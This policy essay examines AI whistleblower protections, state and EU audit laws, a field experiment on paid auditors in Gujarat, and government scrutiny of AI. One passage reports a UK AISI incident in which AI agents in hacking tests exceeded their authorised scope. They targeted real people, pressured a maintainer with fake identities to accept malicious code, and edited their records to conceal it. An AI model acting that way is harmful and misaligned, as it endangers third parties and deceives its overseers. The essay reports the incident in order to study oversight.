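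Laws that protect whistleblowers without paying them have a weaker record. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Richard Moberly (2007) studied the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal to protect employees who report fraud at public companies. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that the Department of Labor decided at the first stage and 6.5% of those that reached an administrative judge. These figures don't count settlements as wins, so somewhat more employees got something. Moberly found that many lost on legal questions, such as whether the law covered them, before anyone decided why their employer had dismissed them.

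His findings are a warning for both AI measures. The federal bill would send complaints through the same Department of Labor procedure, although employees could avoid a slow or hostile decision by going to court after 180 days, as they could under Sarbanes-Oxley. SB 53's vague definition of a covered employee leaves room for the kind of argument that defeated many of the people in Moberly's study. However, the Supreme Court has since made Sarbanes-Oxley claims easier to win. It ruled in 2024 that an employee doesn't have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate, only that her report contributed to the employer's decision.

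Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers whistleblowers awards, and copying the SEC's system into California would achieve little. An award of 30% of the largest penalty for a single SB 53 violation would be only $300,000, while Kokotajlo's equity was worth nearly $2 million. AI employees can already seek an SEC award if they show that a company misled investors. Legal 500 reports that the SEC has settled two such cases against investment advisers who exaggerated their use of AI. An employee with evidence that a developer lied to investors about safety might therefore have more to gain from the SEC than from any AI law.

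### Employers' objections

AI companies have good reason to worry about leaks, because a report about a dangerous model may reveal its training methods or a hole in the company's security. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting whistleblower reports from public records requests and requiring officials to strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't require the attorney general to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The federal bill would let people report to any member of Congress, which carries a greater risk of leaks than reporting to a specialised agency.

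Employers also fear that people will make false claims out of spite or to protect themselves from a dismissal they expect. The standard reply is that employees must have reasonable grounds for their belief, and the Directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information. Companies must still pay to defend themselves, though, and agencies must still read every tip, many of which can be noise. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, but more than 14,000 came from two people, which made most of the noise easy to trace.

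Some employers would prefer whistleblowers to be required to report internally first, so that the company could fix a problem before a regulator heard of it. Business groups asked the SEC for such a rule when it designed its whistleblower programme. The SEC refused but allowed larger awards for people who used internal channels. In most years since, about four in five of the insiders who won awards had raised their concerns inside the company first. The rule would therefore have changed the behaviour of only a minority of them, some of whom may have had reason to fear their managers.

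Companies may also benefit from hearing complaints. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from more than a thousand American companies. Companies whose employees made more reports faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. This may be because well-run companies encourage more reports, but the study gives employers little reason to treat a large number of reports as a sign of disloyalty.

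The security objection is harder to answer. SB 53 lets a court order temporary relief while a retaliation case is pending, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If a court reinstated a dismissed researcher, a company that sincerely believed she had leaked secrets might have to give her access to its most sensitive systems again. The court could probably avoid this by ordering the company to keep paying her without restoring her access. SB 53 also lets the company discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim, but in a dispute like Korbak's the two sides would disagree about whether it was unrelated.

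Adding outside evaluators to the list of protected recipients raises the same worry, since they may also work for rivals. But an embedded evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement and passed the company's checks. Lawmakers could limit this protection to conversations with evaluators whom the company has let in, and to the risks those evaluators came to assess.

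## Laws that require audits, and a field experiment on who should pay the auditor

A whistleblower law helps only when somebody decides to speak up, but under a law that requires audits, an outsider checks the company every year. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to pass such an audit law for frontier developers. The law lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, which is how financial audits usually work. Economists had already found that this arrangement worked badly at factories in Gujarat, India.

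### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028. It covers the same developers as the framework rules in California's SB 53, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and the Illinois House passed it unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice had become law. The report suggests that the companies' support for SB 315 was fairly typical.

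The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements, including whether it has followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. This is an audit in the strict sense, but the company writes much of the standard, so a developer with a vague framework will find it easier to pass than one that made specific promises. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including how it appoints and gives authority to the senior staff responsible for them.

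Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. It's unclear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count as a financial interest.

Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the company published under the Act. The company can make them read sensitive documents on its premises and stop them from copying anything. The Act doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing the models, so a company might argue that neither counts as "materials".

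Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must explain them as far as it safely can. It also sends redacted copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for access to the report, the company can withhold the same kinds of information. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who reads the whole report.

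Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the Act. A company that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company that has to be audited, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

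California's governor signed two audit laws on 9 September 2026. They regulate the auditors and leave developers free to do without them.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result and the companies don't control them. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding sources, but it doesn't have to publish its findings about any company.

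A developer might still want an audit because SB 813 makes it relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm caused by a model. That gives the company a reason to want a favourable audit, which may not be an accurate one. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. Illinois went further by making audits compulsory.

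The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody can sell or carry out certain AI audits in California without registering. Members of the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

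AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek or negotiate a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment did what even the weaker rule forbids, but the rule probably wouldn't have covered that assessment. SB 813 defines these audits as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and METR was studying how fast AI was speeding up research.

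The law also forbids auditors to retaliate against their own staff for whistleblowing, as Carmen Segarra said the New York Fed did to her.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its representative told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The lack of standards is a problem, and the timing of the state laws makes it worse. Illinois will require its first audits in the same month as California's deadline for defining a qualified auditor, and a year before California's register has to open.

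### The EU: outside evaluators and a regulator that can test models itself

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Illinois and California, and the Act has no revenue test. The Act's code of practice asks developers who sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

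Developers choose the evaluators. They can go without them if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if they have searched and found nobody qualified. Evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, and developers publish a summary of their own safety report only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

Under the code, signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had asked for much the same legal and technical protections in their safe harbour proposal.

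The European Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. It may do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

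### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI counts its November assessments towards the accord, and its contracts with the assessors set the terms for access and publication.

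The rules compare as follows:

| | Who is covered | Who chooses and pays | Access | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | The developer, if it wants an audit | Mostly a matter for the contract | Information about the auditor | Loss of designation or registration |
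| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The developer | "Appropriate" access | A summary, where needed | None under the code itself, but the AI Act still applies |
| European Commission's own evaluations | Developers of systemic-risk models sold in the EU | The Commission chooses | Can include source code | Largely up to the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
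| White House Accord | Six signatories | The company | Set by contract in OpenAI's case | Set by contract in OpenAI's case | None |

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could replace the state rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It provided for independent verification organisations and would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the draft would dramatically expand Illinois's audit requirement.

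Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety. But he argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan also introduced the FRONTIER Act that summer. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

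Anthropic had its own proposal. In June it urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, and to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been circulating to congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises how it would work:

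1. Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers may pay them, but not according to the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" reports it to the department within 72 hours. The risk has to involve a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control, and has to threaten harm on SB 53's scale, meaning over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
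3. The department can't stop the model itself. It has to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency may halt the model on its own authority.
4. Federal law overrides state and local rules on third-party audits, public risk disclosures and incident reports.

Illinois would therefore have lost the power to require its own audits. The threshold for blocking a model is also very high. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did serious harm, but an evaluator who had foreseen that attack would probably not have had an "imminent enumerated risk" to report.

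### Anthropic's defence

Critics objected to the draft's override of state laws and its limits on federal power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The blogger Zvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of protecting itself from enforcement at the expense of safety.

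Bullock viewed the draft more favourably. In comments that Zvi quotes, he called it "pretty reasonable" and preferred some of its provisions to the FRONTIER Act's. It specified that auditors would work on a continuing basis and gave them better access to information. But it gave the government almost no power to write further rules and a weaker power to shut a model down. Bullock could see a reason to limit both powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. The News reported that US export controls had led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and that it restored access on 1 July after the government lifted the controls.

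Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted by Zvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see how they would look, and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said any override of state laws should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept their common law on liability. He added that some members of Congress would hesitate to pass any bill that didn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

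Cimino also promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic wanted to make it clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

Setting standards for evaluators, as California's SB 813 does, would be an improvement. But Illinois goes further by requiring a company to hire one, and Cimino didn't clearly promise that. Zvi thought the company was fixing details and still didn't see what was wrong with offering the bill at all. Bargaining usually weakens a bill, so a developer that wants strong audits would do better to start with a stronger draft. But Anthropic may have judged that a stronger one had no chance in that Congress.

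### The experiment in Gujarat

Almost all of these laws and proposals let the developer pay its auditor, and several forbid a fee that depends on the result. A field experiment in Gujarat gives good evidence on whether such a ban is enough to keep auditors honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

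Courts in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state, had ordered the audit scheme in the 1990s. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to get an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited the plant several times, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and wrote a report for the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Board could close a plant that polluted badly or have its electricity cut off.

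Each plant chose and paid its auditor. An auditor who reported too much pollution could expect the plant to hire someone else the following year, so auditors had a reason to report good results even without a contract that rewarded them.

The researchers worked with the Board on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old one. The new system changed four things:

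- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than plants usually paid.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and took the same measurements again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the repeat checks.

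The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, as one would expect if they had chosen numbers that would satisfy the Board and still look plausible.

Across the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 6% of readings. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

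Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which makes sense if they had the most to fear from the Board once it received accurate reports.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, it's hard to say how much each one contributed. The repeat checks alone might have produced most of the effect, or the higher fee may have paid for more careful measurement. The experiment also lasted only two years, and plants might eventually have found ways to influence auditors they hadn't chosen. Still, the Board later adopted random assignment in its own scheme.

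### What carries over to AI

The auditor's incentive to please the client is the part of the experiment that applies best to AI. A developer that picks its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one, just as a plant could, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. METR takes no fee but still needs to be invited back, so paying evaluators from a common pool would do little to change its incentive unless someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

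The repeat checks are much harder to copy. Pollution has a legal limit and an agreed way to measure it, so a second team could visit the same chimney and show that the first had lied. Frontier AI has no agreed measure of danger. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 roughly halved after closer review, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree by as much. If a bonus depended on matching a second evaluator, the first might try to guess what the second would say instead of following the evidence.

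But an audit of conduct often deals with factual questions, such as whether the company ran the hacking test that its framework required before release, or whether the directors received the employees' safety reports every quarter. A second auditor with the same access should usually reach the same answer, and could catch a first auditor who had ignored a violation. Repeat checks would therefore work much better for auditing whether a company kept its promises than for estimating how dangerous its model is.

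Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had many, and taking readings is similar from one factory to the next. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and their skills differ, so a random draw could send biosecurity specialists to study reinforcement learning. A regulator could avoid this by drawing only from organisations qualified for the task, but some tasks might have only one or two.

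Frequent reassignment would also expose each company's secrets to more organisations, several of which work for its rivals. An auditor who measures a factory's smoke learns much less about its business. New evaluators also need time to understand a company's systems, which is one reason for embedding them. A fixed term of several years, which the company could neither shorten nor renew, might be a good compromise. The evaluator would have time to learn the systems and would not need to please the company to keep its contract.

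### What the experiment implies for each law

Illinois lets developers choose their own auditors, which is the feature that caused the harm in Gujarat. Its ban on fees tied to results would probably have changed little there. The state can already charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, and it sets each developer's share. Legislators could extend this system to audit fees and let the emergency management agency pick each auditor from a qualified list. If the companies thought that went too far, the state could instead pay a second auditor to repeat a random sample of audits. That auditor would need the same unredacted documents as the first, which the Act doesn't currently provide for.

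California will soon have much of what it needs to assign auditors, because SB 813 will identify qualified auditors and AB 1405 will register them and collect complaints. But at present, an auditor has even more reason to be lenient than in Illinois, because a developer that dislikes its findings can hire another auditor or stop having audits. The threat of losing the designation helps only if the agency finds out about bad audits, and neither law seems to require regular repeat checks.

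The EU code lets developers choose their evaluators, so it has the same weakness. But the Commission's own evaluations could serve as repeat checks, because its experts don't need the developer to hire them again. These evaluations would deter lenient evaluators most if any developer might face one without warning. Article 92 may not allow that, since the Commission can evaluate a model only if the documents it has are insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate. The Commission would also need enough skilled people for developers to take the possibility seriously.

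The signatories of the White House Accord could act without waiting for a legislature. Six companies could pay into a common fund and let an independent panel choose their auditors. They would give up some control over who sees their secrets, and any of them could still leave if it disliked the panel's choice. But this would be an easy way to test whether the arrangement works for AI.

Anthropic's draft bill would have let developers nationwide pay their auditors and stopped states from requiring anything better. A uniform system has advantages when there are so few auditors, because they would not have to satisfy several sets of rules. But if the system proved as weak as Gujarat's, officials could do little about it, because they would have almost no power to write further rules. The FRONTIER Act's much stronger rulemaking power might let an agency change how auditors are chosen and paid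 without going back to Congress.

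## How governments handle scrutiny of AI they test, buy and use

Audit laws leave most of the checking to private organisations, but some governments also test frontier models themselves. These governments aren't neutral, because they buy the same models for their armies and offices and want AI companies to invest in their countries. It therefore matters how openly a government reports problems in a company's model and how it reacts when somebody objects to its own use of AI.

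### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that they had tested before release. AISI has since produced a Frontier AI Trends Report based on two years of testing in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

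AISI sees much more than it publishes. For its 2025 work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests. The company also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and, by OpenAI's account, concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, though readers mostly have to trust both organisations on this.

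In July 2026 AISI reported a failure of its own after its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In ten of those runs, an AI agent acted without permission on the open internet, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

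In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It used several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided.

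AISI accepted much of the blame. It had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was common in such tests, and it hadn't reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents what they could do online. Some agents went beyond the task's limits because faulty instructions made that seem the only way to finish, but others did so with correct instructions. The behaviour began on 25 July. The exercise had no monitor of its own, so AISI caught the behaviour through general security monitoring three days later.

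AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery, and OpenAI published its own account the next day. AISI depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, but its report named both models and gave the number of runs for each. This was unusually open, though AISI might have struggled to keep the incident quiet, because the agent had left traces on a public website and a stranger had already objected to its code.

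AISI is part of a ministry, so it answers to Parliament. Anyone can ask it for documents under freedom of information law, though it can refuse on grounds such as commercial confidentiality. Few MPs could tell from the records of a hacking test whether the institute had run it carefully. AISI said it would ask METR to review the incident independently, choosing its own reviewer much as developers do, but it hadn't settled the review's scope when it published the report.

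### The confidential American framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) summarises the order, which invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Officials were to design a classified process for measuring what the models can do.

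Lawyers describe the executive order's access period differently. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* says it is up to 30 days before public release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* says the 30 days are counted back from release to "other trusted partners", who may get a model before the public does. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

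Officials had finished the testing framework by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. The public learned from Sam Altman that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. He called the process "productive", which doesn't reveal what the reviewers found.

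The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. That doesn't explain why it can't name the companies that took part or describe its standards in general terms. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, asked the White House to release the framework. The White House didn't answer CBS's requests for comment.

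CAISI, the American testing institute, may contribute to the new reviews. Its existing agreements with developers focus on the risks of hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could download and test without the Chinese company's permission. So the government sometimes publishes unflattering results, but it chooses when. Members of Congress can ask to see the framework, but outside researchers have almost nothing they can use to check whether a review was thorough.

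### Staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon has had an internal critic since 1983, when Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The office checks whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. The director can take concerns straight to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval and must report to Congress every year. A major weapons programme can't move to full production until the director has reported on whether the testing was adequate. The office was responsible for a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the Pentagon issued in December 2024.

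In a memo of 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The salaries of the 48 people cut come to a small fraction of that, so most of the saving presumably had to come from ending contractor support.

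The army, navy and air force each have their own test agencies, which do most of the testing, so the charge of redundancy has some basis. But those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons, and the director's office existed to check their work. It could tell Congress when a service was too optimistic. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that a much smaller office might not be able to oversee critical programmes. CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that the office's plan to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile defence system had contributed to the decision.

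Hegseth's memo documents the size of the cut and his stated reason for it. The evidence that he meant to avoid scrutiny is much weaker, because it rests on anonymous sources and timing. It's unclear whether any AI system has reached troops with less testing because of the cut. The law still requires the reports, so their number may not fall much even if fewer people have time to question what the services tell them.

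### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's case against the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, produced a far more detailed public record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under contracts that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

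The dispute was about both contract terms and safety. Dario Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and a developer may know things about its model's failures that a buyer doesn't. He also argued that surveillance law hadn't kept up with AI, a political question on which a software supplier has no special authority. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

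On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The government then took several measures:

- On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out.
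- About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.
- On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, one known as Section 3252 and the other the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March. It claimed, among other things, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech. To win on that claim, the company had to show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have taken the same measures anyway.

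The government argued that it had acted because of a contract, not speech. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the measures came only after it refused the contract term. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. He also complained that the company wanted to approve operational decisions. He later said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction.

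Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company could not access or change a model once the military was using it, and that the government no longer claimed otherwise. In his memo, Michael linked the growing risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. In April, officials were discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

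The timing of the punishment is weaker evidence than its breadth. Lin gave weight to its coming a day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had set that deadline before Amodei spoke. The breadth is harder to explain. Removing Claude from military systems would protect them from a supplier the department distrusted, but forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude in its unrelated civilian business would not. Section 3252 didn't authorise that wider ban.

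The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, reached a different result on 25 September by two votes to one, considering only the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating the product. It also found that the exclusion followed from the refused contract term and was unconnected to the company's advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

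| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile motive needed | Yes | No |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
| What the department may do | Choose another supplier, but not impose the wider bans | Remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of its contracts |

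The courts also gave different weight to what appear to be the same incidents. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The objection was a comment that an unnamed executive made to another supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

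The two rulings on the supply chain laws can both be right, because Congress wrote the laws differently. The findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, though the D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower measure than the government-wide ban and the boycott. A government might exclude a supplier for refusing its terms and then penalise it further for criticising the government in public.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington because she thought the Supply Chain Security Act also required malicious intent. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could be used against every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The concern is plausible because nearly every developer trains its models to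 refuse some requests, but the defence secretary would still need reasonable grounds for each exclusion.

On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, Lin's order continued to block the wider bans, but the department could keep Claude out of its own work. By June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk.

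Both sides' lawyers could at least argue over internal emails in open court. But Anthropic could afford to sue and expected to lose billions of dollars if it didn't. A small evaluator that relied on government contracts would have much less money for a lawsuit and might keep its doubts to itself. Thirty-eight people working in AI told Lin's court that the measures discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks.

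### China's rules on reporting software flaws

Chinese law gives the state privileged access to reports of software flaws. The *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, which took effect on 1 September 2021, require companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Researchers generally can't publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and they can't share an unpublished flaw with foreigners other than the maker.

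Some of this is ordinary good practice, since publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. The concern is that the state may also use the reports for hacking. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in the Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand* (2023), traced how the ministry's system shares reports with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of unknown flaws. That is plausible, but nobody outside the Chinese government can trace a particular attack to a particular report with much confidence.

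The best-known penalty involved Log4j, a free software component used around the world. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. The ministry learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later. In December the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't at first recognised how serious the flaw was and hadn't shared the information in time.

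The engineer told the people who could fix the flaw, which the regulations allow even when those people are foreigners. Alibaba was reportedly penalised for failing to tell the ministry promptly. It's not obvious that the two-day rule applied, because Log4j was Apache's product, though Alibaba used it in its own products. The suspension was mild for a company of Alibaba's size, but other Chinese companies could easily conclude that, when in doubt, they should tell the state early.

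The regulations would probably cover an ordinary security hole in an AI product. It's less clear whether they cover a way of getting a chatbot to give harmful answers, or evidence that a model deceives its developers.

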